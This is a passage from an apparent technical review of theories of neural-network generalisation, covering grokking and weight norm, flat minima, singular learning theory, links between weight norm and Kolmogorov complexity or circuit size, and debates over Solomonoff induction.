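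In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition and tested how the total weight norm affects generalisation. With normal training, the networks began to generalise at almost the same norm, which varied by only 1–2% as the share of examples used for training changed. The researchers then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm fixed, at levels from 15% below that value to 15% above it. The networks generalised at every level, but the delay before they did so grew exponentially with the norm. By the fitted curve, a 10% higher norm roughly doubles the delay. A small norm therefore makes generalising on this task much faster, but isn't required for it.

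In a small attention network, the delay was even more sensitive to the norm, but layer normalisation changed the effect because it separates the size of the weights from the function the network computes. On a task based on parity, the extra delay at high norms only partly appeared.

Slow learning of the useful feature can also cause grokking by itself. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model whose input contains one weak but perfectly reliable feature among many random ones. The random features let the model fit most training labels quickly by coincidence. The weight on the reliable feature is a product of two numbers, so it grows slowly from a small initial value, like a weak mode in a linear network. Test accuracy therefore rises late, even without weight decay.

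Weight decay can also prevent the model from generalising. In one setting with 400 examples, 360 random features and a reliable feature of size 0.01, weight decay of strength 0.001 removed the reliable feature from the final solution entirely. A small input needs large weights to have any effect, so weight decay penalises using it, however informative it is. The penalty has this effect on the global optimum, to which training provably converges in this model.

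The fit with the smallest norm may therefore not be the simplest, depending on how the data are scaled and how the network is built. Theorems connect the smallest norm a network needs to compute a function to circuit size and to program length. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves one of them, but that theorem concerns global optima and probably does not extend to Bayesian posteriors.

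### Flat minima and rescaled weights

The other family of explanations concerns how the loss changes near a fit. A minimum of the loss is flat if the weights can move some distance without raising the loss much, and sharp if small changes to the weights raise it a lot. The weights at a flat minimum can be written down with less precision, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber used this idea to measure the complexity of a trained network.

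Gradient descent avoids very sharp minima because its steps overshoot them. Near a minimum where the loss is ½sw², the gradient is sw, and a step of size η changes w to (1 − ηs)w. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weight moves away from the minimum. The curvature s is the usual measure of sharpness, and in a network with many weights, the direction with the greatest curvature determines whether training is stable. Larger steps therefore rule out more minima. Small batches in SGD also favour flat minima, and experiments suggest that larger steps and smaller batches can both improve generalisation. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness often rises during training until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there.

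However, sharpness depends on the weights, and different weights can compute the same function. A network with two weights that outputs abx computes the same function when a = b = 1 as when a = 10 and b = 0.1. With the loss ½(1 − ab)², the sharpness at an exact fit is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Rescaling a ReLU network's layers has the same effect, so a network that generalises well can be made almost arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions. Sharpness alone therefore cannot explain why one function generalises better than another.

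One reply is that training doesn't treat all versions of a function equally. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). For a target ab = s with s positive, the flattest exact fit has a = b = √s and a sharpness of 2s. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 therefore can't settle on any function with s above 10, however its weights are scaled. More generally, a limit on sharpness rules out every function whose flattest version exceeds it. Vardi cites a result of this kind for ReLU networks with one input, where SGD with large steps is biased toward smooth functions. This reply concerns trained networks, but researchers have worked out its consequences only for simple models.

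Another reply is to replace sharpness with a measure that rescaling can't change. The function prior P(f) is one, because it counts all the weight settings that compute a function, both sharp and flat. Singular learning theory provides another, which researchers can estimate around the weights of a single trained network.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions, as in neural networks. The theory describes how the Bayesian posterior divides its probability among regions of weight space as the number of training examples n grows. Each region has a free energy, equal to minus the logarithm of its share of the probability, up to a constant that is the same for all regions. To a good approximation,

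free energy ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss per example at the best point in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability.

The coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as we require a lower loss. The table compares two models that each have one weight and a minimum at zero, one with the loss w² and the other with the loss w⁴. It shows the range of values the weight can take at different loss tolerances.

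| Tolerated loss | Width of the range for w² | Width of the range for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

For a small tolerance ε, the widths are 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4). The exponents are the learning coefficients, so the model with the lower coefficient has the larger width.

The log n term follows from this. The posterior multiplies the prior probability of each weight setting by e^(−n × loss), which is close to 1 when the loss above the minimum is well below 1/n and negligible when it is far above. A region's probability is therefore roughly proportional to the volume of weights whose loss is within 1/n of its minimum, which is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is λ log n. With 10,000 examples, the posterior favours the w⁴ model over the w² model by a factor of about 10,000^(1/4) = 10, although both fit perfectly.

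When regions also differ in loss, the amount of data determines which has the higher posterior probability. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50, and another has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 20. With 1,000 examples, the first region's lower loss reduces its free energy by 10 relative to the second, but its higher coefficient adds 207, so the simpler second region is more probable. The two are equally probable at about 31,000 examples, and with more data the more accurate first region becomes more probable.

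In an ordinary statistical model with d weights, where every weight matters and the loss rises quadratically, λ is d/2. Redundant weights don't add to λ, so if the correct settings form a set of dimension c, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it, λ is (d − c)/2. The same difference d − c determines how many examples random fits need in the theorem by Yoshida and colleagues. A weight w adds less to λ if the loss rises as w⁴ instead of quadratically, so counting weights is not enough to find λ.

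Rescaling leaves λ unchanged because stretching some directions and compressing others can multiply a volume by a constant but cannot change the exponent. In the example with two weights, λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), even though the loss is about 50 times sharper at the second point.

The formula has been proved for Bayesian posteriors when n is large. It does not directly describe SGD, whose relation to the posterior has been well tested only for small networks and simple tasks.

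### Measuring the coefficient in language models

The local learning coefficient is the same exponent measured around one setting of the weights, such as that of a trained network. Researchers estimate it by moving the weights in random steps near the trained setting, with a bias toward low loss, and measuring the average rise in loss.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect the coefficient to compression in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They prove that if a model can represent the true source of the data, one can encode n examples by describing a setting of the model and then the data, with a code only about λ log n longer than the best possible one. They also argue, less formally, that rounding the weights of a trained network while keeping the added loss below ε should take about (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. If ε is 1/256, this gives four bits per weight for an ordinary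 model with λ = d/2, and two for a model with half that coefficient.

They then tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved at many stages of training, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each copy's weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the point at which this happened was linearly related to the estimated coefficient, with an R² of 0.98 (where 1 is a perfect fit). Both measures rose during training, so the models became harder to compress.

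This result suggests that the estimates reflect a real property of trained networks at a realistic scale. Rounding the weights and letting them drift are both ways of disturbing them and watching the loss, so the experiment is only partly independent evidence for the estimates. Urdshals and colleagues caution that the estimates depend heavily on the procedure's settings and probably differ from the true coefficients, which nobody knows for large transformers. The experiment also doesn't compare different fits to the same data, so it cannot show that training is more likely to produce fits with low coefficients.

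### Why error correction can count as simple

A low learning coefficient resembles a short description, since unused weights add to neither the coefficient nor the description's length. But the two are not the same, as programs running on an unreliable machine show. Suppose a universal machine reads a program one symbol at a time, and each symbol has its own small probability ε of being misread. These probabilities are the model's weights. The loss measures how far the machine's outputs are from the correct ones, and is lowest when there are no misreadings.

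If misreading a symbol once can make the output wrong, the loss grows as ε², and the symbol adds up to 1/2 to the coefficient, like an ordinary weight. If the program still gives the right answer after one misreading of that symbol, the loss starts with a higher power of ε, so it is flatter around zero, as w⁴ is flatter than w². In general, a symbol that can be misread s times without changing the answer adds at most 1/(s + 2), so tolerating one misreading lowers this maximum from 1/2 to 1/3.

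A program can gain this protection by running its calculation three times and taking a majority vote. Suppose the original program has 100 symbols that each contribute 1/2 to its coefficient, and the instructions for repeating and voting add 20 more symbols. If the contributions add up, the original has a coefficient of 50 and the protected version has one of at most about 43. The posterior would then favour the protected program, although it is 20% longer and takes three times as long to run. So a bias toward large volume can work against both short programs and fast ones.

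This argument concerns Bayesian posteriors over noisy programs, and it is unknown whether training gives neural networks a similar preference. One possible sign of such a preference is that some transformers contain backup attention heads, which take over a task when researchers disable the heads that normally perform it.

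## Is a network with small weights a short program?

Weight decay penalises large weights and has no term for program length. But for one class of networks, Musat proved that the smallest weight norm a network needs to compute a function depends almost entirely on the function's Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of its shortest program. If the same held for the networks people usually train, it would help explain why small weights and good generalisation often go together.

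### Networks that can run any program

Musat's theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. One neuron determines when the network outputs a symbol. Another determines when it halts, so the network can run programs that take longer on some inputs than on others. The network works on a row of positions that starts with the input and grows by one position on each pass, so it never runs out of memory. Such a network can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by using this row as the machine's tape. Longer computations need no extra weights, since every pass uses the same ones.

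Each weight must be a whole multiple of a small step δ, up to a fixed maximum. Without this restriction, a single weight could hold unlimited information in its decimal places. The restriction also makes the norm easy to interpret. Every non-zero weight has a size of at least δ and so adds at least δ² to the sum of the squared weights. If all the non-zero weights have size δ, the squared norm is δ² times their number. According to the theorem,

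smallest squared norm / δ² ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

### From weights to a program

One half of the proof turns any looped network into a program. Suppose the network has N non-zero weights, all of size δ.

1. Delete every neuron that has no non-zero incoming weights. N weights can feed at most N neurons, so the remaining tables of weights have at most about N rows and N columns, however large the network was.
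2. List the non-zero weights row by row. Naming the column of each one takes log₂ N bits. The number of entries in each row and the values of the weights add only a few bits per weight.
3. Add a fixed program that reads the list and simulates the network.

The result is a program of about N log₂ N bits. K(f) cannot be larger than that, so N must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

### From a program to weights

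The other half stores a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights. A single non-zero entry in a 1,024-by-1,024 table can be in any of about a million places, so its position carries 20 bits of information even if its value carries none.

Musat encodes an n-bit program as a square table whose entries are either 0 or δ. Two counters made of neurons step through the rows and columns. At each step a ReLU reads the current entry, and the network uses these readings to write the program into its row of positions. A fixed set of further weights then runs the program, as an interpreter would. The number of weights in the counters is proportional to the table's width and is negligible when n is very large. The network therefore needs about n/log₂ n non-zero weights, which matches the minimum from the first half.

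For a program of a million bits, the formula gives 1,000,000/19.9, or about 50,000 non-zero weights, but Musat's proof uses about 375,000 non-zero entries, 7.5 times as many. At this size, the table in the proof has about 2,500 rows and columns, which is only about six entries for each bit of the program, so an entry's position carries much less than 20 bits. The ratio falls slowly as programs get longer, to about three at a billion bits and about two at a trillion. A wider table would need fewer non-zero entries but longer counters.

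### What the norm leaves out

Neither K nor the norm of a looped network measures running time, so a short, slow search can have a much smaller norm than a large, fast lookup table. A preference for small weights in these networks is therefore a bias towards short programs, which can conflict with a bias towards fast ones. In a network without loops, each extra step of computation needs its own weights, and the corresponding theorems relate the norm to circuit size instead.

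Musat expects the result to hold for most looped designs that can imitate any Turing machine, but real networks, unlike the one in the proof, have limited memory, and most have no loops. The theorem also compares functions only in the limit of high complexity. For a simple function such as parity, the fixed weights that run the program could easily outnumber the weights that store it.

A related bound applies more directly to trained networks. If a looped network fits all n training examples and always halts, its error rate on new data is, with high probability, below about (N log₂ N)/n plus smaller terms, where N is now the squared norm divided by δ². With N = 1,000 and a million examples, the main term is about 1%. The bound holds for any training method, but it is useful only when the trained weights are small.

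### The best network and the typical network

The link to program length is strongest for the global optimum of the loss with weight decay. Musat proves that, in the limit of complex tasks, this optimum compresses the training data about as well as the best program could, counting both the program's length and the bits needed to correct its errors. A single strength of weight decay would not work for tasks of every size, because the penalty, in units of δ², must be about log₂ of the total description length. For a description of a million bits, the penalty is about 20 bits per non-zero weight.

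Musat also asked whether random weights favour short programs, as experiments on the function prior of small ReLU networks might suggest. Suppose someone draws every weight of a looped network independently from the same distribution, and the network grows without limit. What happens depends on the expected number of non-zero weights:

- If this number also grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero.
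- If it stays finite, almost every network outputs nothing, whatever its input.

The second result makes sense because a few non-zero weights in a huge network rarely connect. If 100 are scattered across layers a million neurons wide, two will seldom meet at the same neuron, so no signal gets through. A prior over short programs has to give a fixed share of its probability to small networks that work, which neither case does.

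Using the norm itself to set the probabilities also fails. Suppose a function that needs N non-zero weights gets a probability proportional to β^−N, for some fixed number β. There are roughly N^N such functions, because each weight can go in about N places. With β = 10 and N = 100, that means about 10^200 functions, each with a relative probability of 10^−100. The sum of these relative probabilities grows without limit as N increases, so no rescaling can make them add up to 1.

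This negative result is partial, because a network with many non-zero weights and a large norm may still compute a function with a short program. Musat leaves open whether random networks of this kind favour such functions. The result does show that a theorem about the smallest weights that compute a function does not by itself give a prior over functions.

### Charging for program length directly

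Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a training objective based on program length instead of studying an existing penalty. They used the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that lets a sender transmit the training labels in the fewest bits. The total includes the bits that describe the model and the bits that correct its mistakes:

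description length = −log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(labels | inputs, h).

Here h is a setting of the weights, and α(h) is a probability that the sender and receiver agree on beforehand. The choice of α determines which networks count as simple. Shaw and colleagues prove that, for transformers, some choices of α make the shortest description at most a constant longer than the best one using a program with the same limits on time and memory. As those limits rise, the description's length comes within a constant of the best that any program can achieve.

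In Shaw and colleagues' construction, extra tokens in front of the input hold the program, and the other weights act as an interpreter. A longer running time requires more layers, but the description does not grow if all layers share the same weights. They also considered storing the program in the transformer's ordinary layers, but with the methods they examined, the description of those layers would grow as the square of the program's length. Musat's construction avoids this growth because weights of zero add nothing to a norm.

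The α chosen to make the objective trainable gives weights shorter descriptions when they cluster around a few values. Experiments tested the objective on parity, with some sequences longer than those in training. For comparison, one transformer started with weights compiled from a handwritten program.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer sequences |
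|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | usual loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| From a program | description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled solution scores far better on the objective than the others, and it works at every length tested. Yet gradient descent from random weights found a network whose description was about 3,000 times longer. Training also failed to find the short solution when a small network only had to copy its input, so the problem is not limited to parity. In that test, the preferred weight values had merged into a single cluster. These are two small tasks, but they show how far training can end up from the global optimum that such theorems describe.

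### Solomonoff induction

The theory behind these proposals dates from 1964, when Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict a sequence using every possible program at once. In Solomonoff induction, each program of length ℓ starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ. The method discards programs whose output contradicts the data, then gives each possible next symbol a probability proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that predict it.

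Suppose a program of N bits generates a sequence of 0s and 1s. It starts with a weight of 2^−N and is never removed, because its predictions are always right. Each time the weighted majority predicts wrongly, the programs in that majority are removed, along with at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1, so after N mistakes at most 2^−N is left, and all of it belongs to the correct program. A sequence from a 1,000-bit program can therefore cause at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is. No computer can carry out the full method, because no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever produce another symbol.

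Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks share this preference for low Kolmogorov complexity, and that it suits them to many kinds of problem because real data also have low complexity. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained image networks on them. The networks generalised well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. A bound based on how much the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

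They also measured the probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to number sequences generated by formulas such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability of a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probabilities. Even GPT-2 models with random weights favoured short repeating patterns. The formulas used only addition, multiplication and whole-number division, so their length is a much narrower measure than K.

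Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers do too little computation on each input to carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects more broadly to using compression as evidence, because any good general-purpose predictor exploits visible statistical patterns and so compresses data that contain them. Good compression is therefore necessary for Solomonoff-style prediction but does not show that a model weights programs by 2^−ℓ. Pseudorandom sequences, such as the digits of π, would be a harder test.

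### Simple on which machine?

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction can explain why networks generalise, partly because program length depends on the choice of universal machine. For any sequence, we can choose two machines whose values of K differ by as much as we like. Musat's theorem avoids this problem only in the limit of very complex functions, where changing the machine no longer matters.

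Sterkenburg also objects that calling a network an approximation of Solomonoff induction means little. Approximations usually limit the length and running time of the programs. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can design a universal machine that, within those limits, runs only that predictor. By this standard, a predictor that always predicts a 1 is also an approximation of Solomonoff induction.

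Approximations also lose the guarantee that makes the original attractive. Sterkenburg supports this with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. A program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. The argument applies to every neural network that a computer can run.

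Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity is responsible for the guarantee. Feeding the machine bits from a biased source instead of fair coin tosses defines the same family of universal predictors, but a program's probability then no longer depends only on its length. The guarantee holds because the mixture gives some weight to every predictor in a very broad class.

For these reasons, Sterkenburg interprets the LZ-like prior of small ReLU networks as one particular inductive bias rather than a substitute for a universal one. The finding is still interesting, but it leaves open which data suit this bias. Experiments on other networks support this interpretation, since changing the nonlinear function or the spread of the random weights can change the bias considerably.

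### Information the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity means nothing without a description language. They measure program length relative to the information the learner already has. They give the universal machine an extra tape, which they call the learner's information vantage point. It holds all this information, such as software, past data or a copy of the web. A string counts as simple if a short program can produce it using the tape. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a learner with web access can obtain it with a short command. The tape also contains any programming language available to the learner, so the choice of the underlying machine matters much less.

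The main theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues limits the regret of Solomonoff induction, meaning how many more bits it loses through poor predictions than a rival predictor does. On any data, the regret is at most the information that the rival's code contains about those data beyond what is on the tape, plus a constant. A predictor with next year's share prices in its code could do far better than Solomonoff induction, but nobody can write it today. A long string of random numbers in its code would give it no such advantage. They also prove that no short program can create the missing information. The theorem therefore guarantees that no method within the learner's reach would do much better than Solomonoff induction, but not that its predictions will be accurate.

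This answers much of the objection about the choice of machine, but deals less well with the objection about approximation. The theorem assumes unlimited computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any computable predictor can do infinitely worse than one that confidently makes the opposite predictions, which is a version of Putnam's argument.

They also think Goldblum and colleagues have left out a step. To say that data and networks both have low complexity, one has to specify the language used to measure complexity and explain why it is the right one. By their no-free-lunch argument, past success with a language cannot be the whole explanation.

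The regret bound applies to an ideal predictor, and real networks may not behave like one. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's weight settings produce functions that much narrower networks can also compute. Narrow networks resemble small circuits more than short programs. Nobody has shown that this bias extends to short programs in general, or how practical optimisers affect it.

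### Learning from random programs

Training data can also supply a preference for short programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, built a programming language with seven instructions, generated random programs and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. They trained networks to predict the next symbol of the programs' output. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so a perfect predictor of these outputs would be a version of Solomonoff induction with limits on time and length.

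They also proved that the programs need not be sampled by fair coin tosses. Under mild conditions, a different sampling distribution still gives a universal predictor, but relative to a different machine. They used this result to generate 137 times as many interesting programs for training. The proof also supports Sterkenburg's point that universality does not determine which bias to choose.

Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Transformers trained only on these outputs also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In a separate experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences from simpler random sources, for which they could compute the best possible predictions. Large transformers matched those predictions on sequences of up to 256 symbols, the length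 used in training.

However, the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols. LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory, did best on the simpler sources. A short program for the best predictor would work at either length, so the transformers had probably learned a method that depended on the length of the training sequences.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the no-free-lunch theorems still apply to sequences outside the training data, so the bias toward short programs in the training data cannot fully explain why the networks succeed on new sequences. The architecture or the training method must also contribute a suitable bias. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that this bias could be the known preference of random networks for simple functions, but they did not test this in their experiments.

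### When a good approximation fails

A network trained in this way will always fall somewhat short of the ideal predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much this increases prediction error. Let η be the network's excess loss in bits per sequence, averaged over the training distribution. If the test sequences come from the same distribution, the total prediction error rises by at most an amount proportional to η. For a single source with a share w of the training distribution, it can rise by an amount proportional to η/w. When the sources are programs weighted by length, w is about 2^−K, where K is the source's complexity in bits, so the possible increase doubles with each extra bit.

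The worst case is a network that predicts well except after a rare opening. Suppose one opening occurs in one of every million training sequences, and the network assigns probability 1/2 to each of the 10,000 binary symbols that follow it. The average loss rises by at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits per sequence, which would be hard to notice. But for a source that always begins with this opening, all 10,000 predictions are useless. A low average loss therefore does not show that a network has learned every short program in its training distribution, let alone the longer ones.

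Putnam's argument also limits where Li and Teng's bound can apply. If a computable network had a finite η relative to full Solomonoff induction over endless sequences, its total error would be finite on every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out. The bound can therefore apply to real networks only if the programs or the sequence lengths are limited, as in the experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues. Within such limits, more training data from a rare source lowers the bound on the network's error on that source. Making the source 100 times more common, with the same η, divides the η/w term by 100.

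## Does training find small circuits?

Musat's theorem links small weights to short programs only in looped networks. In an ordinary feedforward network with fixed weights of limited precision, one pass is equivalent to running a fixed Boolean circuit. Circuit size reflects both description length and the number of operations performed on each input, so a preference for small circuits would be both a simplicity bias and a speed bias, if speed is measured by total operations.

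Small circuits generalise well because there are few of them. Each gate is one of three types and takes its inputs from at most two others, so there are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates. Picking out one circuit of 1,000 gates takes about 21,500 bits. If such a circuit fits hundreds of thousands of random examples, it is unlikely to have done so by luck.

### The minimum circuit size problem

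The minimum circuit size problem asks whether any circuit with at most s gates computes a given table of outputs. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, the answer is always computable, because a computer can try every circuit. It can also check a proposed circuit quickly, which puts the problem in the class NP. Researchers have studied the problem since the 1950s, but as of March 2026 they did not know whether it is among the hardest problems in NP, according to *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026). No known algorithm did much better than trying every circuit, and the formula above gives about 10^62 circuits with only 20 gates.

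It is more plausible that training finds fairly small circuits for the kinds of functions that occur in practice than that it finds the smallest circuit for any data. Nobody has a fast method for finding the smallest circuit in every case.

### Turning circuits into networks

Turning a circuit into a network is comparatively easy. In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) replace each gate with a small block of neurons and keep the wiring. Their gates work on real numbers and include addition, multiplication, square roots and taking the larger of two numbers. If a circuit computes a function to within an error of ε, the network computes it to within 2ε. The network's size depends on the number and type of gates.

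Older estimates of network size depend only on how smooth the function is. By one standard measure, the square root of x is as rough as a typical path of Brownian motion, the random jitter of a particle in a fluid, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. The older estimate is therefore the same for both, about 1/ε² neurons for an error of ε. The circuit-based estimate for the square root is about 1/ε neurons, which is 100 times smaller at an error of 0.01, ignoring constants.

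The difference is larger for finding the shortest routes between every pair of k towns. A standard algorithm takes about k³ steps. The number of non-zero weights in the compiled network grows only as log(1/ε), while the smoothness-based estimate grows as (1/ε)^(ck²) for some constant c. These results show only that such networks exist, and training may never find them. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that architectures hardly differ in their ability to represent functions.

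### When an average costs no more than its parts

Jacot looks for a setting in which gradual improvement could lead to small circuits. For a function f with real-valued outputs, let C(f, ε) be the size of the smallest Boolean circuit that computes f with a root-mean-square error of at most ε. Smaller errors need more gates, and Jacot groups functions by how fast the number grows:

C(f, ε) ≤ c × ε^(−γ).

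If γ = 3, for example, halving the error takes up to eight times as many gates.

When γ is above 2, the set of functions that satisfy this bound is nearly convex, meaning that an average of any number of functions in the set satisfies the same bound with c multiplied by a constant that depends only on γ. Convexity lets a learner move in a straight line from any function in the set to a better one without leaving the set. There is no such path between individual circuits, because no gate is halfway between an AND gate and an OR gate.

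A random sample of functions can estimate the average of a million functions without a circuit for every one. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so about 1/ε² small, crude circuits give a rough value. Jacot's proof then adds corrections from more accurate circuits. These corrections are smaller, so they need smaller samples, and only a handful of functions need the largest and most accurate circuits. If one accurate circuit already needs more than 1/ε² gates, the sampling increases the total number of gates by only a constant factor. Jacot calls this regime "harder than Monte Carlo", after the usual name for estimation by random sampling.

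Suppose γ = 3, c = 1 and the error is 0.01, so that each function needs up to a million gates. Averaging a million such functions with a separate circuit for each would take up to 10^12 gates. By the formula in Jacot's proof, about two billion gates are enough, and the same number would be enough to average a billion functions.

Jacot argues that real tasks lie far inside this regime. Jacot infers a γ of about 18 from how fast language models' test loss falls with more data. At that γ, halving the error could take about 260,000 times as many gates. The inference is rough because the formula behind it applies to squared error, and language models minimise a different loss.

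### How far a network can be pruned

Boolean circuits still can't change gradually, so Jacot turns to residual networks, or ResNets, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Jacot defines a complexity measure on their weights, which in simplified form is

R = sum over all weights of (size of the weight × how strongly the output responds to it).

Unlike sharpness or the weight norm, R stays the same when a network's weights are rescaled without changing its function, because the output responds more strongly to a weight that has shrunk. The theorem's version of R uses worst-case responses instead of typical ones.

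One half of the theorem shows that a network with a small R can be pruned into a small circuit. The pruning deletes most of the weights at random and enlarges the rest, so that each weight keeps the same average value. Weights that contribute more to R are more likely to be kept. By an approximate calculation, about (R/ε)² weights are enough to keep the output within ε of the original. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 weights, even if the network started with a billion. Each remaining weight takes a modest number of gates, so the circuit is roughly that size. In place of the exponent 2, the rigorous proof gives one that can be as close to 2 as one likes.

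The other half constructs a ResNet from circuits. If bits are written as −1 and 1, AND is the minimum of two numbers, OR is the maximum, and NOT flips the sign. A few ReLU neurons can compute each operation. None of these operations amplifies a change in its inputs, so each gate adds only a limited amount to R.

Reading the digits of a real-valued input is harder because a small change in the input can change many digits at once. In decimal notation, moving from 0.4999 to 0.5000 changes every digit after the point. Jacot's network therefore evaluates the circuit at the grid points surrounding the input and averages the answers, giving nearer points more weight. It then adds further circuits on finer and finer grids, each correcting the ones before.

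The last correction uses the largest circuit but changes the output by only about ε. If that circuit has S gates, the whole network has an R of about εS. Pruning this network back into a circuit leaves about (εS/ε)² = S² gates, so converting a circuit to a network and back can square its size.

### What the theorem leaves open

Because of this squaring, if the smallest circuit that approximates a function to within some error has 1,000 gates, minimising R guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. By the counting argument for small circuits, guaranteeing good performance on new data would then take about 1,900 times as many examples.

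Jacot suspects the gap is this wide only when a circuit's intermediate steps are very irregular. For a function composed of smooth steps, each with ten inputs and two derivatives, the best possible γ is 5. The theory guarantees 6.5 in that case, whereas squaring the size would give 10.

The gate count in the construction half also penalises long, thin circuits. A circuit of 1,000 gates counts as about 3,200 if it has ten levels of 100, and as 10,000 if it has 100 levels of ten. Jacot thinks this penalty is probably an artefact of the proof.

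The function's smoothness matters more, and it appears on both sides of the bound. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes a threshold needs only a tiny circuit. But a ResNet can only approximate the jump with a steep ramp, and R grows with the steepness. A learner that minimised R might therefore favour a smooth function over one that jumps, even if the smooth function needs a larger circuit.

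Nobody has shown that ordinary training minimises R. Weight decay penalises the square of each weight, whatever its effect on the output. Jacot reports preliminary signs that the barriers between good and bad solutions disappear as networks grow, and that each escape from a saddle roughly corresponds to learning one more sub-circuit. That would fit the saddle-to-saddle picture, in which networks gain a few working units at a time. Learning one sub-circuit at a time would also make the search far easier for functions that are sums of small circuits. There are up to about 10^1,016 circuits with 200 gates, but a learner that could find ten 20-gate parts one at a time would search only about 10^62 candidates for each part. Jacot leaves the proof that gradient descent does this to future work.

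### Random fits and narrow networks

A preference for small circuits might not depend on gradient descent. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) study networks found by guess and check, which draws random weights until the network fits the training data. They assume that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and that a much narrower network, the teacher, could produce all the correct labels.

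A wide network with one hidden layer computes the teacher's function if some of its neurons copy the teacher's and all the others have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of these other neurons can then take any values, which means that many settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has five hidden neurons and the wide network has 1,000. Only 1,500 of the wide network's 101,000 weights need particular values. If each weight has 16 possible values, a random draw of the weights matches the teacher with probability at least 16^−1,500.

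Guess and check will therefore probably stop within roughly 16^1,500 draws, so it is in effect choosing from a list of that length. This takes far fewer examples than choosing among all 16^101,000 settings. For an error below 10% with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 42,000 examples instead of 2.8 million. A learner restricted to networks of the teacher's size would need about 14,000, so a random fit generalises almost as well as a narrow network, even though it need not be narrow itself.

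In deeper networks, extra width raises the bound much more, unless each neuron has its own scaling factor, as some normalisation methods provide. Setting that factor to zero can then switch the neuron off. Even so, every added neuron raises the bound a little, so the bound becomes useless for infinitely wide networks. Musat's negative result about random weights in unlimited looped networks is consistent with this.

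It is unclear how narrow a teacher network can be on real tasks. ResNet18, an image classifier, has an error of about 30% on the ImageNet photographs. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that their bound could account for this performance if a version of ResNet18 with an eighth of the channels and about 241,000 weights could produce the correct labels. Failing to train such a network would not show that it doesn't exist, because narrow networks are much harder to train.

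The theorem also implies that the share of the volume occupied by fits with a high error shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. Gradient descent would have to be strongly biased towards these fits to end up at one, though the theorem does not rule out such a bias.

### Networks that are logical formulas

Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, study a small network whose weights correspond exactly to a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF is an OR of several ANDs, such as (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄). Its length is the number of variables in it, counting repeats, so this one has length 4.

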